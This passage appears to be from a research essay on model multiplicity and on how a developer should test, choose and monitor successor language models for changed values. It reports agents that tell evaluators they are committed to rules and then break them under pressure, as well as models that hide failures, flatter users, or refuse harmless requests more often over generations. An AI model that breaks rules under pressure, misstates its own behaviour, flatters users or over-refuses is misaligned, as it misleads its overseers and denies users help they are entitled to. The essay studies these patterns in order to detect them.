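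They measure this variance by running the same agent again in a fresh session. The model's weights are the same, so the runs differ only in the random choice of words. The resulting standard is much narrower than one based on retraining, and narrower even than one based on new post-training seeds, so a retrained copy of the same model could easily fail it.

Kang and colleagues tested three open models on 96 workplace scenarios in which someone presses the agent to break a rule. They ran each model through every scenario five times in each of four set-ups, for a total of 5,760 runs. Gemma complied 97.1 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 94.5 per cent and GLM 93.8 per cent. Repeating a session changed these rates by 0.8 points or less. The models come from different companies, so none of them is another's successor.

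| Swap | Difference in compliance | 95% interval | Verdict of Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 | Behaviour changed |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 | Behaviour changed |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 | Behaviour preserved |

The swap between Gemma and DeepSeek is a borderline result, because the interval almost reaches zero and Kang and colleagues did not correct for testing several pairs. The verdict that GLM and DeepSeek are the same is based only on finding no difference between them, and the interval for that pair includes 3.3 points, the difference that counted as a change between GLM and Gemma. Despite their similar totals, GLM and DeepSeek could also disagree in up to 11.7 per cent of runs, the sum of their rule-breaking rates (6.2 and 5.5 per cent).

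Kang and colleagues gave all three models a persona and past events, which raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no clear effect on the other two, so a developer should test a successor with the instructions its customers actually use. Before each scenario, the researchers also asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. A separate model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for commitment to the rules, and every answer scored 4 or 5, including those from agents that went on to break the rules. Questions that only ask a model what it would do could therefore miss a change that appears under pressure.

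## Choosing among equally good successors, once and over several generations

If a successor passes the test, its answers differ from its predecessor's by no more than those from a rerun of training might have. Some will conclude that the difference is ordinary training variation and no evidence of changed values. Researchers who study fairness in automated decisions tend to argue instead that if an equally good model would have behaved differently, nothing forced the developer to release this one, so the developer is responsible for the choice.

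### The case for treating it as ordinary variation

Suppose a successor differs from its predecessor only slightly more than a model retrained with the old recipe does. The company could have released the retrained model as a routine update, and probably nobody would have said its values had changed. It seems unfair to hold the successor to a stricter standard.

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) discusses a similar argument about hiring by the legal scholar Pauline Kim. When an employer switches to an equally accurate model that treats two groups more equally, some applicants lose jobs they would have got under the old model. Kim holds that this is not unfair to them, because nobody has a right to one equally accurate model over another. Users of a chatbot could hardly have a stronger claim to the predecessor's leanings, which also depended on which training run the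 company happened to release.

This argument explains the source of the difference, but the difference still affects users. If repeated training runs of one recipe produce models that admit anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent of their failures, a company could replace a model that admits 85 per cent with one that admits 35 per cent and truthfully call the change ordinary variation. Its customers would still hear about far fewer failures. If "values" means the tendencies an outsider can measure, the model's values have changed, and the test leaves open only whether the new recipe caused the change. Kim's argument also gives the company more freedom than it might want, because if nobody has a right to a particular model, the company is not bound to the first successor it trains.

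### The case for holding the developer responsible

Black and colleagues describe a "crisis in justifiability", because a lender can't justify rejecting someone by citing its model's accuracy if an equally accurate model would have approved them. Better training won't necessarily solve this problem. Models become more alike as they approach the best possible predictor, but real models are far from it, and the flexible models that improve accuracy are also more sensitive to random choices in training. For value questions, there is no best possible predictor for better models to converge on.

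They also distinguish arbitrary choices, which nobody thought about, from random choices, which somebody deliberately left to chance, as when a city allocates public housing by lot among equally needy families. A company that trains one successor, checks its benchmark scores and releases it has made an arbitrary choice of values. Black and colleagues warn that a developer who selects on accuracy alone may make an "arbitrarily bad pick" in terms of fairness, and the same should hold for refusals and honesty.

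Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, doubt that arbitrariness alone wrongs anyone. They consider what a rejected borrower might mean by calling a decision arbitrary. She probably doesn't mean that it followed no rule, because an algorithm always follows one. If she means that it served neither the public nor her own interests, her complaint is about a duty to serve those interests, not about arbitrariness. If she means that the lender used a tool that served the lender's aims badly, she is claiming that the lender owes it to her to pursue its own profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty.

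Creel and Hellman allow some exceptions. An employer who advertises one set of criteria and applies another may wrong the applicants who relied on the advertisement, although they are unsure how often reliance is enough. Reliance matters when a company replaces a model. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, then update its model before she reapplies. Ganesh and colleagues point out that such advice may no longer hold under the new model. Similarly, a company that publishes a policy on how its chatbot behaves has made something close to a promise, and a clinic that builds a service on the chatbot is relying on that promise.

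Creel and Hellman worry more about scale. If one employer's software rejects graduates of Williams College because of a quirk in its training data, the graduates can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use the same software, or different software trained on the same data, those graduates may lose access to much of the job market for no good reason. They therefore recommend making decisions less uniform, for instance by adding some randomness, instead of trying to remove every arbitrary rule.

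This argument about scale carries over fairly well to chatbots, because a single model may answer millions of people. If one training run happens to produce a model that refuses questions about a common medicine, every user who asks will get the same refusal. The argument is weaker for opinions, since nobody loses an opportunity when a chatbot prefers libraries to sports grounds. Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about how harmful scale is. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm for all decisions of one kind raises the risk of systematic exclusion. Black and colleagues note that lenders who all maximise accuracy may still use different models, because so many models are equally accurate.

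A developer probably doesn't owe anyone an explanation for every answer that a rerun would have changed. It has less of an excuse if it could easily have found a better successor and never looked.

### Searching for a better successor

American discrimination law already has a rule of this kind. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender may be liable for a practice that harms one protected group more than others, even without intending it. The lender's defence is that the practice meets a legitimate business need that no "less discriminatory alternative" could reasonably meet as well. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, claim that when an algorithm has a disparate impact, an equally accurate and less discriminatory one almost always exists. They want the law to require defendants to show that they made a reasonable search for one before using their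 model.

A developer could owe its users a similar search. A successor inside the set can still have bad values, because membership depends on its capabilities and a minimum safety standard. If every model trained with the old recipe flatters its users, a successor that flatters them will look ordinary. There may also be an equally capable successor whose values are closer to the predecessor's. In the worked example with 200 value questions, reruns of the old recipe gave different answers from the predecessor on 16 to 28 questions, and the successor did so on 26. If runs of the new recipe vary about as much as runs of the old one, another run might have differed on only 17 and solved just as many coding and maths problems.

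Discrimination law clearly favors a smaller gap between groups. For values, the closest thing to a neutral target is the predecessor's behavior, which is a good target only if it was acceptable. A company whose old model rarely admitted failure should not look for a successor that matches it in that respect.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes a search that starts from the most accurate model and looks, within the tolerance, for the model with the smallest gap in error rates between its best-treated and worst-treated groups. A developer could similarly choose the successor whose largest change on any topic is smallest. That rule would have counted against the successor in the worked example, which changed nine of its 20 answers about oversight.

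For a language model, the search means training several successors, discarding those that fail the capability or safety conditions, and comparing the rest on value questions. Repeating only the post-training costs less, but the resulting candidates will refuse much the same requests.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, set out four limits on the legal version of this search. One familiar problem is overfitting, which both Ganesh and colleagues and *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) mention as a risk of choosing among many models. The candidate that looks best tends to be one whose measurement error was in its favour. Suppose the candidates truly change 13 per cent of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement adds error with the same standard deviation. The candidate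 that looks best out of five will typically appear to change 9.7 per cent of answers but really change about 11.4 per cent. A developer should therefore measure the chosen successor again on questions that were not used to choose it.

### Combining models or abstaining

A developer can also combine several candidates. Suppose each training run has a 70 per cent chance of producing a model that recommends the library on a particular question. Two single models give the same answer 58 per cent of the time. If the company polls five models and takes the majority answer, the panel recommends the library 84 per cent of the time, and two such panels agree 73 per cent of the time. A panel's answer therefore depends less on chance in training. Polling doesn't help on a question that splits the runs evenly, because two panels agree only half of the time, as two single models do.

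Polling suits questions with a short list of possible answers, but chatbots mostly write prose, which is hard to put to a vote. Asking five models also takes about five times as much computation as asking one. It would be more practical to poll the panel during training and teach a single successor the majority's answers. A panel also can't correct a fault that all its members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues averaged five reward models, the resulting assistant still wrote far too many lists.

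Picking a model at random for each request, which is close to what Creel and Hellman recommend, would stop one model's quirks from reaching everybody. But a user who asked the same question twice might get opposite advice. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* notes that the people involved often dislike randomisation, and that combining models makes decisions harder to interpret.

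Abstaining means giving no answer where good models disagree. A bank can pass the application to an employee, and a chatbot can set out the arguments for the library and the sports ground and let the user choose. Nobody can consult the reruns during a conversation, so the developer would have to identify contested topics beforehand and train the successor to abstain on them. The developer should count a topic as contested only if a sizeable share of the reruns gives the minority answer, so that the list doesn't grow with every added rerun.

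Abstaining works for opinions but not for requests, because declining to help is one of the options in dispute. If half the reruns explain how to pick a lock and half refuse, a model that abstains is also refusing, so the developer has to decide which response it wants.

### Reconciling predictions

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) trained many classifiers of several kinds on four prediction tasks, kept the best 25 for each task, and edited their predictions until they nearly agreed. Their most effective method, pairwise reconciliation, uses a set of cases with known outcomes.

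1. Find the two models that disagree most.
2. Collect the cases on which one model's probability is clearly higher than the other's.
3. Check these cases against the known outcomes to see which model is further off.
4. Shift that model's predictions for these cases by z.
5. Keep the shift only if it reduces the model's error by a set amount. If it does, make the same shift for new cases on which the two models disagree in the same way.

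They repeat these steps until the models nearly agree or no further shift helps. The size of the shift is

z = λ(ȳ − f̄) + (1 − λ)(c̄ − f̄)

Here f̄ is the model's average prediction for the collected cases, ȳ is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, and c̄ is the average prediction of all 25 models. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the outcomes count compared with the 25 models' average. Suppose the model predicts 70 per cent on average, the outcome occurred in 40 per cent of the cases, and the 25 models average 50 per cent. With λ at 0.5, the shift is half of −30 plus half of −20, or −25 points, which lowers the model's average prediction to 45 per cent.

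The table compares the results with those from averaging the 25 models. Two models disagree about a case if their probabilities differ by more than 5 percentage points.

| Task | Disagreement between models | Accuracy after reconciliation | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −99.7% | +0.28% | +0.37% |
| New arrest (COMPAS) | −99.8% | −0.73% | +0.43% |
| Moving home | −90.5% | +0.99% | −0.06% |
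| Travel time | −96.1% | +2.58% | +2.61% |

Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little loss of accuracy. But it was more accurate than the best single model on only one of the four tasks, so its main benefit is agreement. Haghighat and colleagues also measured how far each prediction was from the outcomes of similar cases, and reconciliation reduced that error by only 1 to 5 per cent. When models make the same mistake, they don't disagree about it, so reconciliation doesn't correct it.

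A second method, local patching, moves each model towards the outcomes of similar cases. The two methods together reduced the same error by 6 to 14 per cent, but accuracy fell slightly on all four tasks. The group got better accuracy by first correcting outliers, which are cases whose recorded outcome contradicts what nearly all the good models predict.

Reconciliation needs known outcomes to decide which model is wrong and whether a shift has helped, but value questions have no known outcomes. A language model developer could set λ to zero, which moves every model towards the average, but it would have no way to tell whether the average is an improvement. It could use its written policy in place of outcomes wherever the policy gives an answer, but this amounts to ordinary post-training. The method is more useful for factual questions. Haghighat and colleagues also suggest training one simple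 model to reproduce the reconciled predictions, and a developer could do the same with a panel's majority answers.

### Keeping the rejected candidates

A company that trains ten candidate successors and chooses one has nine left over. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the benefits and risks of having many good models. An attacker can often make a single simple model fail by changing a few facts about each case. An institution with other good models in reserve can switch without retraining to one that doesn't have the same weakness. On the COMPAS data, more diverse collections of decision trees were more robust to attack. But they also let an attacker reconstruct the training data more accurately, because each model reveals something different about the data.

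This is a good reason for a language model developer to keep the candidates it rejected. If users discover that the successor hides its failures, the developer may be able to replace it with another candidate within days. It would have to test the replacement for the same fault, since candidates from one pre-training run have a lot in common. The privacy result is a reason to be careful about publishing all ten models or sharing them widely within the company. Hsu and colleagues studied decision trees, linear models and simple neural networks, so the size of the risk for a chatbot trained on personal messages or medical text is unknown.

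### Why small changes can add up

Companies replace their models repeatedly, and differences too small to matter in one replacement may matter after five if they accumulate. Whether they accumulate depends on what each new model takes from the last. A tendency, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests, can be measured in units of its standard deviation across reruns of a single recipe. Let X₍g₎ be the tendency of generation g, with zero as the original recipe's average, and let Z₍g₎ be a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

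If the developer trains every model from scratch, using nothing from the previous one, and the recipe's average stays the same, X₍g₎ = Z₍g₎, so the fifth generation is typically no further from the average than the first.

If each model's training is centred on its predecessor's actual behaviour, then X₍g₎ = X₍g−1₎ + Z₍g₎. The Z₍g₎ are independent, so their variances add, and the standard deviation after g generations is √g, or about 2.2 after five. The tendency is still equally likely to go up or down.

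Selection can push a model's values in one direction over several generations. Suppose the company trains ten candidates around each predecessor and always releases the one that refuses most often. If the candidates' tendency to refuse follows a bell curve centered on the predecessor's, the highest of the ten will average 1.54 standard deviations above it. The tendency therefore rises by about 1.5 standard deviations per generation, and by 7.7 after five.

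| Generations | Centre stays the same | Centred on the predecessor | Centred on the predecessor, most extreme of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 15.4 |

The first two columns of results give the standard deviation, and the last gives the average rise. Chang and colleagues found a spread of 3.4 percentage points in refusal rates. With that spread, five generations would typically move the rate by 7.6 points if each model were centred on its predecessor, and by about 26 points if the company also picked the most extreme candidate each time.

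Each of those steps is inside the set for its generation, because the released model is one of ten ordinary runs. The single-step test would often miss the drift too. With 19 new reruns around each predecessor, it would flag a given step about 20 per cent of the time and would have roughly a one in three chance of flagging none of the five.

A company might well choose the candidate that customers like best, and customers may prefer a model that flatters them. If liking and flattery have a correlation of 0.3 among the candidates, flattery rises by 0.3 × 1.54, or about 0.46 standard deviations, per generation. After five generations it has risen by about 2.3 standard deviations, although the company never set out to choose a flattering model.

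### Evidence that models inherit opinions

These calculations matter only if successors inherit something from their predecessors. This could happen through distillation, for example, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tested whether opinions pass from teacher to student when the training material contains no opinions.

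The researchers used pairs of 8-billion-parameter Llama models that they had trained to lean towards opposite groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each of these teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, covering pronouns, academic knowledge and school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned three smaller student models on those answers and gave them survey questions. Students of the Democratic-leaning teacher sided with Democrats more than students of the Republican-leaning teacher did. The same pattern held for all three student models, all three benchmarks, and the education and religion groups. It also held for survey questions that the teachers' opinion training had not covered.

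A developer therefore can't prevent inheritance just by excluding its old model's answers to opinion questions from the successor's training data. Two of the students came from different model families than their teachers, so the effect doesn't require a shared starting point. But the researchers deliberately gave the teachers opposite leanings and measured only the gap between the two teachers' students. An ordinary predecessor with milder views would presumably pass on less, and none of these students was a company's real replacement for its teacher.

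Partial inheritance would slow the drift. If a successor takes on a fraction ρ of its predecessor's distance from the original average, then

X₍g₎ = ρX₍g−1₎ + Z₍g₎

With ρ at 0.5, the standard deviation never exceeds 1.15, hardly more than with no inheritance. Picking the most extreme of ten successors each generation would raise the tendency by about 3 standard deviations before it levelled off. With ρ at 0.9, the standard deviation could reach 2.3, and the same selection could raise the tendency by about 15 standard deviations. No published study appears to have estimated ρ for a commercial model and its successor.

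The models in the study leaned further than their training examples did on the topics those examples covered. This amplification mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, and it was weaker or absent on topics the training had not covered. If a predecessor with mild leanings wrote its successor's examples, each generation might lean further than the last on the topics the examples covered.

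Leanings can also persist when a developer continues training an existing model. The researchers took 11 models that ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic and trained them further on various mixtures of opinion. Training the models to copy example answers from a roughly balanced mixture removed the leaning in every case. Preference training on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and some models trained with reinforcement learning could not reach an even balance with any mixture. A successor built by preference training on its predecessor may therefore keep most of its predecessor's views, even if the new data are neutral.

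### Keeping a fixed reference set

The single-step test uses a moving reference set, which the company rebuilds around each new predecessor. This suits customers who rely on the current model. But small steps can add up even when no single one stands out, so the company also needs a fixed reference set, made up of one early model and its reruns. It should compare every later successor with both sets.

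In the example with ten candidates per generation, the fifth successor would be about 7.7 standard deviations from the original average. A fixed set of 19 reruns would almost certainly detect this change, because the most extreme of 19 ordinary runs is typically about 2 standard deviations from the average. If the tendency had instead drifted at random for five generations, the fixed set would detect a change about a third of the time, compared with about 5 per cent if there had been no drift.

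With a fixed set, the company doesn't have to retrain any models after the first generation, but it does have to store their weights, the questions, the question formats and the version of the classifier that scored the answers. If it stored only the old scores, a new classifier could create an apparent change or hide a real one. Later successors will probably be much more capable than the original, but they will still meet the one-sided capability conditions. Hsu and colleagues found that a set of good models remains valid when the data shift slightly, which may help as benchmarks are revised. That result concerns performance, so it doesn't guarantee that the models' answers to value questions will stay similar.

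The fixed set will also flag changes that the developer made on purpose. If a developer decides that its models should admit more failures, every later successor will be far from the original on honesty. The developer can then start a new fixed set, but it should publish the reason and keep the old set. If it starts a new one at every release, it has only a moving set.

The company should also limit the total change, measured in ordinary units, because a limit on each release does not limit the total. Suppose it allows the refusal rate for harmless requests to rise by up to 3 percentage points per release, starting from 5 per cent. After five releases the rate could be 20 per cent, and a customer who had stayed throughout would get four times as many unnecessary refusals as at the start, although every release met the limit.
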